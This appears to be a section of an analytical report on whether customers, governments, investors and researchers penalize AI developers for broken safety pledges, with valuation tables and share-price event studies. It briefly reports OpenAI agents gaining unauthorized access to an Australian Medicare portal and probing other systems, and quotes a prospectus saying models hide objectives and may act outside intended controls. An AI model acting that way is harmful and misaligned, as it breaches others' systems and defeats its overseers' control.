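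Most of the shift reflects lower prices at OpenAI. Its average price per token fell 42 percent in those four weeks, so its customers would have spent much less for the same amount of work. Its share of tokens fell by only 3.1 points. Total token volume rose 37 percent, so firms bought about 27 percent more tokens from OpenAI than a month before, and about 46 percent more from Anthropic. Figures for single weeks are also unreliable. Kharazian found that across all of October, token spending grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic.

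### OpenAI's revenue stall

OpenAI's annualized revenue then stopped growing. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, according to anonymous sources quoted by the *Wall Street Journal* and summarized by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. This implies that OpenAI had expected around $62 billion. Revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

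The *Journal*'s sources blamed the revenue shortfall on GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. One of them recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding instead. GPT-6.2 can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released it in November and revenue was already flat in October. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that both consumers and businesses spent less than the company expected in each month.

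Lower prices probably contributed. If a company cuts its price per token by 42 percent, customers must buy about 72 percent more tokens to spend the same amount. Landymore reports that OpenAI's annualized figure combines active subscriptions with projected customer usage, though OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. The company did say that its annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

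The stall began within days of the Medicare and US government disclosures, so the timing would also fit a reaction to safety concerns. But neither Forlini nor Landymore reports anyone at OpenAI or among its customers linking the two, and businesses in Ramp's token sample were giving OpenAI more work in October.

OpenAI may have lost more business through its caution than through its incidents. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Customers who might have paid for it had nothing new to buy until GPT-6.2 appeared, which may explain some of the lost growth. This is speculation, but it fits the October stall better than a complaint about a model that did not yet exist does.

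### Did anyone leave over safety?

Ramp comes closest to linking business losses with a developer's conduct. Besides Kharazian's remark about Anthropic being "cool", Ramp lists "policy stances" among the reasons customers have turned against OpenAI or Anthropic, along with product updates and billing changes. It does not say how many customers did so or name any. Policy stances also cover much more than safety pledges, and the obvious example in May 2026 was the Pentagon dispute.

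Ramp names two people who took up Claude after the Pentagon deal, the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz, and neither was buying software for a business. Companies rarely have a reason to announce that they have left a supplier, especially if they might return for a better model, so the lack of named cases is weak evidence that none exist. But businesses do complain publicly about price and reliability. In May, three months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Kharazian listed the threats to its lead as high costs, outages, usage limits and declining quality, and did not include the abandoned promise.

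Businesses may also give more weight to safety when they first choose a supplier than when they decide whether to leave one. In February, Anthropic won about 70 percent of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI, according to Ramp. Its reputation for caution may have helped, but Ramp's index cannot separate that effect from the effect of its reputation for good coding tools. A preference for cautious suppliers would reward a developer for its general image, but it would discourage a particular breach only if new buyers heard about the breach and cared.

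### The Pentagon as a customer

The US government is a large enough customer to seriously penalize a developer by itself. In 2026 it penalized Anthropic because the company insisted on its limits. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems, and gave OpenAI a contract that Quiroz-Gutierrez puts at $200 million.

Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, a small direct loss for a company growing so quickly. According to EMARKETER, its annualized revenue passed $19 billion in early March, up 36 percent from two weeks earlier. That increase of about $5 billion was 25 times the contract's maximum value. The designation could have cost Anthropic much more if other businesses had treated it as a warning, or if Pentagon suppliers had dropped Claude to protect their own contracts.

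Business adoption of Anthropic's products rose faster in the month after the designation than ever before, and Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". A judge had temporarily blocked the designation by then, which may have reassured some of them. Ramp's index is also a poor guide to the firms with the most to fear. Large defense contractors are unlikely to manage their spending through Ramp, so some could have dropped Claude without the index showing it.

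The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

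The appeals ruling had no visible effect on business customers either. Anthropic's share rose from 43.8 percent in September to 44.8 percent in October, its largest monthly gain since July. The company had kept to its limits and lost a government contract, but it had continued to win private contracts.

Other developers may still learn from the episode that restraint is risky. Most have less demand for their products than Anthropic does, and a company that depended on government work could not afford to lose it. A customer that punishes restraint increases G, the gain from breaking a pledge in the earlier condition for keeping one, because breaking the pledge also saves the contract. Private customers would have to value the restraint enough to offset that increase. Anthropic's private customers may have done so, but the company was already growing so fast, and for so many other reasons,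 that its growth does not show how much of their business came from the refusal.

### Public bodies that might have stopped buying

Governments have responded to safety incidents mostly as regulators. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over its sexualized images of real people. The blocks took users away from the developer by cutting off public access, but they did not address what the governments themselves would buy. Within days of the blocks, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks, the Associated Press reported.

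Australia's grievance was even more direct because the government itself was the victim. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a Medicare statistics portal in June, but the public didn't learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Emails and text messages obtained for Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that officials had also worried about it privately.

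The Australian government ordered an urgent review of whether its laws could deal with hacking by AI (The News International, *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack*, 2026). It also sped up plans to retire its vulnerable computer systems (The Queenslander, *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech*, 2026). OpenAI apologized and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The review could eventually lead to rules that cost OpenAI money, but none of these steps stopped an Australian agency from buying its products.

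The Australian government may have had little OpenAI business to cancel. Its first contract with the company, a one-year deal with the Treasury in June 2025, was worth $50,000, according to Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025). That is about a millionth of OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026. The second contract, for which only OpenAI was invited to bid, was also small. At that time the government's technology agency was encouraging departments to use public tools such as ChatGPT for routine official information. A ban on such use across the public service would have had a more symbolic than financial effect, though other governments might have copied it.

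The US agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents had probed reacted even more mildly. The Securities and Exchange Commission stressed that "no nonpublic information was accessed", and the Department of Education said it had found no sign of an effect on its website or databases, Condon reports. Asked about AI dangers, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". No agency is reported to have dropped OpenAI's technology, whereas Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's seven months earlier.

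## Investors: valuations, funding rounds and share prices

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a report by The Information that Forlini cites. A company that spends this much depends on investors, who could do it more harm than any single customer but have seldom tried. The valuations of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all rose after alleged breaches, and the sharpest known falls in the shares of OpenAI's partners followed reports about OpenAI's revenue.

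### How investors could penalize a breach

When a share price falls because investors expect customers to leave, the underlying loss comes from the customers. Investors can also impose costs of their own.

A lower share price hurts a company's existing owners because they must give up more of the company to raise the same sum. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a "post-money" valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new cash, according to Sacra's profile *OpenAI*. Gallagher gives the valuation without the cash as $730 billion. The new investors received 14.3 percent of the company. If an accusation had cut the $730 billion by 4 percent, they would have received 14.8 percent for the same money. The existing owners would have been $29 billion poorer on paper, but OpenAI would still have raised $122 billion.

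A refusal to invest matters more if the company needs the money. OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet in December, a person familiar with its finances told Forlini, which would last almost three years at the rate it is expected to use cash in 2026. But Sacra cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, so it can't do without investors for long. Anthropic needs investors less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

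Investors can also write conditions into a contract. Sacra reports that Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI includes $15 billion at the start and $35 billion that depends on conditions. An investor could similarly hold back money until an outside auditor confirmed that a developer had run its promised safety tests. The pledge would then be enforceable, but only by that investor, who could also waive it.

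Shareholder votes are a weaker threat, because founders often control them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before first selling shares to the public, the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The trust could penalize a broken pledge by replacing directors, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

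Shareholders at other companies have voted on AI risks, though not on broken safety pledges. In December 2023, about 21 percent of votes at Microsoft backed a proposal by the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on AI-generated misinformation. Similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2024 won less than a fifth of the votes, and the founders' extra voting power was enough to defeat them. A shareholder who supports more disclosure about misinformation might still ignore a company's delay in publishing a model card.

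An investor who loses confidence can also sell. Heavy selling lowers the price at which the company can issue new shares and the value of the shares it gives staff, though it takes no money from the company directly. Owners of shares in private companies usually can't sell whenever they like, so they are unlikely to do so within days of an accusation.

### Valuations before and after the accusations

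A private company's valuation stays the same until its shares are next sold. OpenAI's employees later sold about $7 billion of shares at the same $852 billion valuation as the March round, according to Sacra.

The table lists these prices beside the main accusations and incidents. OpenAI announced its October 2024 and March 2025 valuations, while *The New York Times* and Reuters reported those from its employee share sales in February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's first two valuations come from its own announcements, as listed in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The next two come from Nolan's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Landymore gives Anthropic's valuation at its flotation, its first sale of shares to the public. The xAI figures come from press reports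 of its January funding round and its merger into SpaceX.

| Developer | Date | Valuation | Accusation, revision or incident since the previous price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2024 | $80 billion | |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $157 billion | Superalignment team denied promised compute |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $300 billion | None of the main cases |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | $500 billion | None of the main cases |
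| OpenAI | March 2026 | $852 billion | GPT-5.3-Codex released without extra safeguards; Pentagon contract |
| OpenAI | December 2026 | $1.25 trillion sought | Agent incidents |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | $61.5 billion | |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $183 billion | None of the main cases |
| Anthropic | February 12, 2026 | $380 billion | None of the main cases |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $965 billion | Promise to pause dropped |
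| Anthropic | November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | Agent incidents; criticism of its August risk report |
| xAI | January 2026 | About $230 billion | Missed framework deadline; Grok Code Fast 1; Grok image scandal under way |
| xAI | February 2026 | $250 billion | Grok image scandal |

In every completed sale in the table, the developer's valuation was at least as high as in its previous sale. The largest rise after a weakened pledge was Anthropic's. Investors valued the company at $380 billion on February 12, 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which removed the promise to pause, took effect on February 24. Three months later, new investors valued the company at two and a half times as much.

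Investors did not abandon Anthropic, but growth can hide a smaller penalty in valuations, as it can in user counts. Suppose a developer's value grows 8 percent a month and it sells shares every six months. Its valuation should rise 59 percent between sales. If a breach permanently removes 4 percent of its value, the valuation rises 52 percent instead. An outsider could not distinguish this from growth of 7.3 percent a month with no penalty, which would also raise the valuation 52 percent. A 4 percent loss was enough to deter the hypothetical developer in the earlier example, so a penalty large enough to deter a developer could easily go unnoticed.

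Dividing each valuation by annualized revenue removes some of the effect of growth. In March, OpenAI was valued at about 34 times its annualized revenue, which The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* reported as roughly $25 billion. In December, it sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its revenue. Investors were therefore being asked to pay about a quarter less per dollar of revenue after the agent incidents than before.

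Anthropic's ratio of valuation to annual revenue fell too, from about 27 in February to 22 when it went public. The second figure is based on its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, multiplied by four. Investors normally pay less per dollar of revenue as a company's growth slows, which could explain both declines. The two companies' ratios are not comparable, because Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

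xAI's prices are even less informative. It announced its $20 billion round on January 6, when the scandal over Grok's images was only days old, so investors had probably agreed on the terms already. In the merger, Elon Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, and the $250 billion was not a price that independent investors had bargained over. xAI has had no separate valuation since then.

OpenAI's fundraising in late 2026 comes closest to a refusal by investors. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered its target valuation. It was still struggling to complete the round in early December. These difficulties came just after months of disclosures about its agents, but Deutscher and Forlini both suggest slower revenue growth as a reason, and Landymore adds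 an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter. The reduced target valuation was still 47 percent higher than the March valuation.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic published its prospectus, the part of the S-1 that describes the company to buyers, on October 26. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models used inside the company could undermine its safety research or operate "outside of our intended controls". It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they were aligned might decline.

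Some of these warnings bear directly on the company's pledges. A promise to act when a model crosses a threshold is useful only if the developer notices in time. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes Anthropic as admitting that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred".

Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that safety could reduce their returns. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this duty could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

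Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In this reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other developers did not, but would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Its central business plan was to use AI to speed up AI research, and it said it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. An investor who believed this had a financial reason to want Anthropic's safety pledges to stay loose.

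A prospectus is meant to tell buyers what could reduce the value of their shares, so harm to other people belongs in it mainly when it could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales. This is a reply to Chakravorti (2026), who objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing had little about the risks to everyone else. The filing's warnings also protect the company, since investors who knew that its safety measures might fail will find it harder to argue later that it deceived them. Those investors may also have paid less for their shares because of that risk, in which case the share price would fall less if the measures failed.

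In the plainest warning about reputation that Nolan quotes, Anthropic said that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contract protections. Investors reading this would learn that keeping a commitment can also damage a company's reputation.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) observed that extinction is a strange risk to put in a prospectus, which lawyers were still drafting at the time. If everyone dies, it makes no difference whether someone owned Anthropic shares or government bonds. An investor who fears extinction therefore has little financial reason to sell, and selling does not make that person any safer. Share prices should reflect the risk of smaller disasters much better, because investors would survive them and lose money.

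### The flotation as a test

Anthropic sold its shares two weeks after an unfavorable report on its safety disclosures. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR saw. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

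On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported the finding for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But investors could not check the conclusion because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

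Anthropic then changed what it told investors. In its first amendment to the S-1, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it wrote that it had "met this threshold", based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said the model had probably not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the safety report was about a single model, while the November 10 filing was about the company's future research.

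Nine days after the second amendment, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They closed 17 percent higher that day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, a few days after a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

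The first-day rise is poor evidence that investors approved of Anthropic's conduct. It measures the gap between the price set by Anthropic and its bankers and the price at which the public would trade. All the safety news was already out when they set the $83 price, so any penalty should have lowered that price, and the shares could still have jumped afterwards. Landymore reports that the resulting $1.5 trillion valuation was slightly lower than expected. Safety concerns could explain this, but the US stock market also fell that month, and Mowshowitz had described Anthropic's 45 percent revenue growth in the third quarter as disappointing. If safety concerns had reduced the company's value by 4 percent, they would have lowered the share price by about $3.50, which is too little to identify in a company that had never traded before.

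It's also unclear which way the news should have moved the price. AI research that speeds itself up alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may bring shareholders better products sooner, and Anthropic had told investors that its business depended on it. METR's criticism was closer to an accusation of misconduct, but Anthropic's public statement was literally true because the estimate of 1.97 was below two. The sale does show that a leading developer could raise $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a flotation, while well-known critics called it unsafe.

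### The market's response to a voluntary delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

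Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher, Nolan reports. They closed up 15.86 percent, at $106.45, according to a Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The rise added $190 billion to the company's market value. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent that day. If Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the index, they should have risen 2.9 percent, which leaves an abnormal return of about 13 percent.

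The assumption about how the shares normally move is a guess. The British study of financial penalties estimated normal movement from 260 days of earlier trading, but Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days. The shares were also unusually volatile, having fallen below $83 the week before and already recovered to about $92. 정 thinks bargain hunters contributed to the new rise.

Other news makes it harder to attribute investors' reaction to the delay. The same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in some modern cryptography, and shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8 to 12 percent. Investors may have concluded that Anthropic's unreleased models were more powerful than they had thought. Announcing a delay could have strengthened that impression, since a company has more reason to delay a powerful model than a weak one.

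Still, investors did not punish Anthropic for slowing down. They value the company mainly for the profits they expect many years from now, so six weeks is a short delay, and it could pay for itself by preventing a theft or a serious accident. Nolan had suggested in April that withholding Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, could also "pay off in the long run". Investors more than doubled the company's valuation in May.

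If shareholders tolerate short delays, a developer has less to gain (a lower G) from breaking a pledge to finish its tests, even if nobody would punish the breach. The share price on November 30 is weaker evidence of how shareholders would react to a long pause, such as the one Anthropic had promised before February, because a long pause could let rivals overtake the developer.

### OpenAI's partners as a proxy

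OpenAI has no public share price, but some of its partners do. Oracle has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power over five years, The Next Web reports. CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of AI chips, has an $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank has committed $60 billion to it. If OpenAI's prospects worsen, all three should lose value.

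Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell sharply on April 28, 2026, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and revenue. OpenAI dismissed the report as "clickbait". The shares fell again on October 8, which *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* (Moadel, 2026) attributed to the way such companies had financed their expansion. A German report from around the same date, *Nvidia, Oracle und CoreWeave fallen* (2026), blamed new revenue figures from OpenAI. The largest falls, recorded in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes*, came on December 4, after the *Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

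| Date in 2026 | News about OpenAI | Oracle | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28 | Missed targets for users and revenue | −7.7% | −7.4% |
| October 8 | New revenue figures | −5% | −7% |
| December 4 | Revenue about 20% below target | −9.4% | −12.2% |

SoftBank's shares fell almost 10 percent in Tokyo after the April report. There is no comparable record of partners' shares falling when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, or when the Medicare breach became public in September. The difference is suggestive, but reporters cover shares that plunge and mostly ignore those that barely move. A proper comparison would need each partner's abnormal return on every disclosure date, including dates when its shares barely moved.

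Partners' share prices are also an insensitive measure of a developer's loss of reputation. If a quarter of a partner's value depends on OpenAI, and a safety scandal cuts OpenAI's future profits by 4 percent, the partner's shares should fall by 1 percent, assuming its business with OpenAI shrinks in proportion. That fall would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. A report that OpenAI might be unable to pay for its computing power is a much more direct threat to the partner.

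Even the large fall on December 4 is difficult to interpret. CoreWeave lost 12.23 percent and the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.37 percent. Assume that CoreWeave's shares normally move twice as much as the index (b = 2) and have no trend of their own (a = 0). Then

expected return = 2 × (−2.37%) = −4.74%

abnormal return = −12.23% − (−4.74%) = −7.49%

By this estimate, CoreWeave lost about 7.5 percent of its value because of the day's news. The abnormal return would be −9.9 percent with a b of 1 and −5.1 percent with a b of 3.

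But Nvidia, whose chips fill CoreWeave's data centers, also had bad news that day. Its shares fell almost 8 percent after Semafor reported that it would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was already investigating Nvidia, reportedly over possible accounting problems. Intel, AMD and Broadcom each fell 7 or 8 percent, according to Deutscher, and several of CoreWeave's competitors fell further, including Nebius and Iren, which each lost 11 percent. CoreWeave's unexplained loss is 7.5 percentage points when measured against the Nasdaq, but little more than 1 point when measured against Nebius and Iren.

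Neither comparison gives the true effect of the news about OpenAI. The competitors' shares may have fallen partly because that news made investors doubt the demand for AI computing in general, so subtracting their losses would remove some of the effect. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, warn that this problem is especially serious for AI, because news about one developer can move share prices across whole industries. They suggest trying several benchmarks, leaving out companies that the news affects, and looking at price changes within the day. Minute-by-minute prices might separate the effects of the two stories if investors learned of them at different times.

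Anthropic's shares rose 4 percent on December 4. Deutscher suggests that investors may have seen OpenAI's difficulties as good for its main rival. Forlini notes that Anthropic was by then trading about 45 percent above its offer price.

### Why OpenAI did not list in 2026

OpenAI had also planned to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially in June, hoping for a valuation above $1 trillion. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it aimed to list by 2027. Sacra reports that in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety.

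Altman's reason is plausible. OpenAI was dealing with its agents' attacks on other people's systems, and the pressure on a newly listed company to show growth every quarter could make it harder to hold back a model. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. In April, The Next Web cited reports that Friar thought the company was not organizationally ready and preferred a 2027 listing. Both safety and commercial concerns could have played a part, and Altman's statement doesn't show how much safety mattered.

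The postponement may also have hidden a penalty. If OpenAI's bankers expected investors to demand a discount because of the agent incidents, the company could have avoided it by not selling, and outsiders would have had no lower price to observe. OpenAI did try to raise money privately that autumn and met resistance, but the reported doubts were about its finances.

### Safety as a legal and political risk

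Investors may care about safety mainly because governments and courts could make failures expensive. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, calls AI safety "a real investment risk" but treats it as an operational problem. As AI agents gain access to real systems, a failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases or a loss of trust among business customers, though only the loss of trust would be a reputational penalty.

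Governments already have some power over a developer's value. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a threat to its IPO. In June, PitchBook (2026) provisionally scored the company's governance at 8.0, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5. That range was the widest on its scorecard because the prospectus had not yet settled who would control the company. Investors who follow such analysis take account of safety arrangements, even if they don't react to each accusation.

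The research on polluters supports this view, since their market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties. If AI investors behave the same way, they have no reason to react much to most alleged breaches, because California's maximum fine is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its flotation.

A breach could still matter to these investors if it made new laws more likely. If strict regulation would cut a developer's value by 20 percent, and an incident raises the chance of such regulation from 30 to 35 percent, the developer's shares should fall by about 1 percent. Its rivals' shares should also fall, since the new rules would apply to them. But if customers left the developer because it broke its word, some would move to its rivals, whose shares should rise. Now that Anthropic is listed, its share price after the next serious OpenAI incident could help show which effect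 is larger.

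## Researchers: who left, where they went and what it cost

Losing a leading AI researcher can hurt a developer more than losing almost any single customer or shareholder, because few people can do the work and rivals compete to hire those who can. Many safety staff have left OpenAI since 2024, and by 2026 some were leaving Anthropic too. Their accounts supplied much of the evidence for the alleged breaches, but no departure is known to have made a developer stop breaking a pledge.

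### Why researchers could have more power than customers

Competition for staff pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep these researchers.

Departures can reduce a developer's profits by delaying its models. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the hypothetical developer with $100 billion in future profit would lose about $800 million if departures delayed all of that profit by one month. A delay of just over five months would cost it $4 billion, the loss needed to deter it from breaking its pledge. A shorter delay would be enough to deter it if a rival overtook it in the meantime.

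Employees can also see breaches that outsiders cannot. Kahn's report on OpenAI's compute pledge, for example, depended on insiders. If the risk of insiders talking raises a developer's chance of being caught from 10 to 50 percent, the loss needed to deter a breach falls from 20 percent of the developer's future profit to 4 percent. A resignation can therefore make the threat of losing customers and investors a stronger deterrent, even if the company fills the vacancy within a week.

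The people most likely to object to a broken safety pledge are often not the ones a company needs to release a product on time. If the people who test a model for dangerous abilities leave, the company may release it sooner. A breach seriously hurts the company when the engineers who train the model object too, because the model will probably be late if they leave.

### Leaving or protesting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization in decline. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When someone leaves, the organization loses a customer or worker, but its managers may not learn what went wrong. They learn that from complaints, which they can ignore unless the people complaining might also leave.

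Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. Its most demanding customers switched to trucks instead of fighting for better trains, and the railway could survive without their money because the government supported it. An AI developer with plenty of cash and applicants could similarly lose its sternest critics without changing course.

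Loyal members take longer to leave, which gives their objections more time to change the organization. Hirschman thought this mattered most when an organization's output affects everyone. A customer can escape a bad washing machine by switching brands, but a researcher who quits over the risk of a catastrophe still has to live with that risk. This gives the researcher a reason to stay and push for change, and the reason gets stronger as the danger grows. Hirschman saw that people can also use this reasoning as an excuse for never leaving.

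### Who left and what they said

The table lists the best-documented departures, with the reasons people gave in public.

| Date | Person and position | Stated reason | Destination, if known |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | Anthropic |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder | To focus on alignment and hands-on research | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
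| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness | Independence and freedom to publish | Nonprofit policy work |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT | — |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's safeguards research lead | Pressure to set aside "what matters most" | Left to study poetry |
| March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics | Too little deliberation before the Pentagon deal | — |
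| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems | Left as OpenAI merged safety with research | — |
| August 2026 | Joe Benton, Anthropic safety researcher | Developers are racing, and outsiders cannot see the danger | METR |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Anthropic's safety practices | — |
| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI safety staff | Dismissed for a "breach of trust", which they dispute | — |
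| October 2026 | David Robinson, lead writer of OpenAI's launch safety reports | OpenAI's "culture is broken" | — |

Leike's resignation is the most clearly connected to an alleged breach, because his team had not received the compute OpenAI had promised. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint that safety culture had suffered over several years, so the compute was one of several grievances. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024.

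Schulman said when he left OpenAI that its leaders had supported alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support, though he is often counted among the protesters. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that he later left Anthropic too, and in February 2025 joined a company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Brundage also left on good terms. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes his view that he would have more impact outside the industry, and reports that OpenAI offered to support his work.

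The researchers who resigned in early 2026 had different reasons. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) grouped that February's departures from OpenAI and Anthropic as warnings about risk, but Hitzig, who left OpenAI, objected to advertising. Sharma, who left Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*) but did not accuse the company of breaking a particular promise. Both left before February 24, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

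In July, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on July 24. The executive may have been Heidecke, whose departure became public the next day. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

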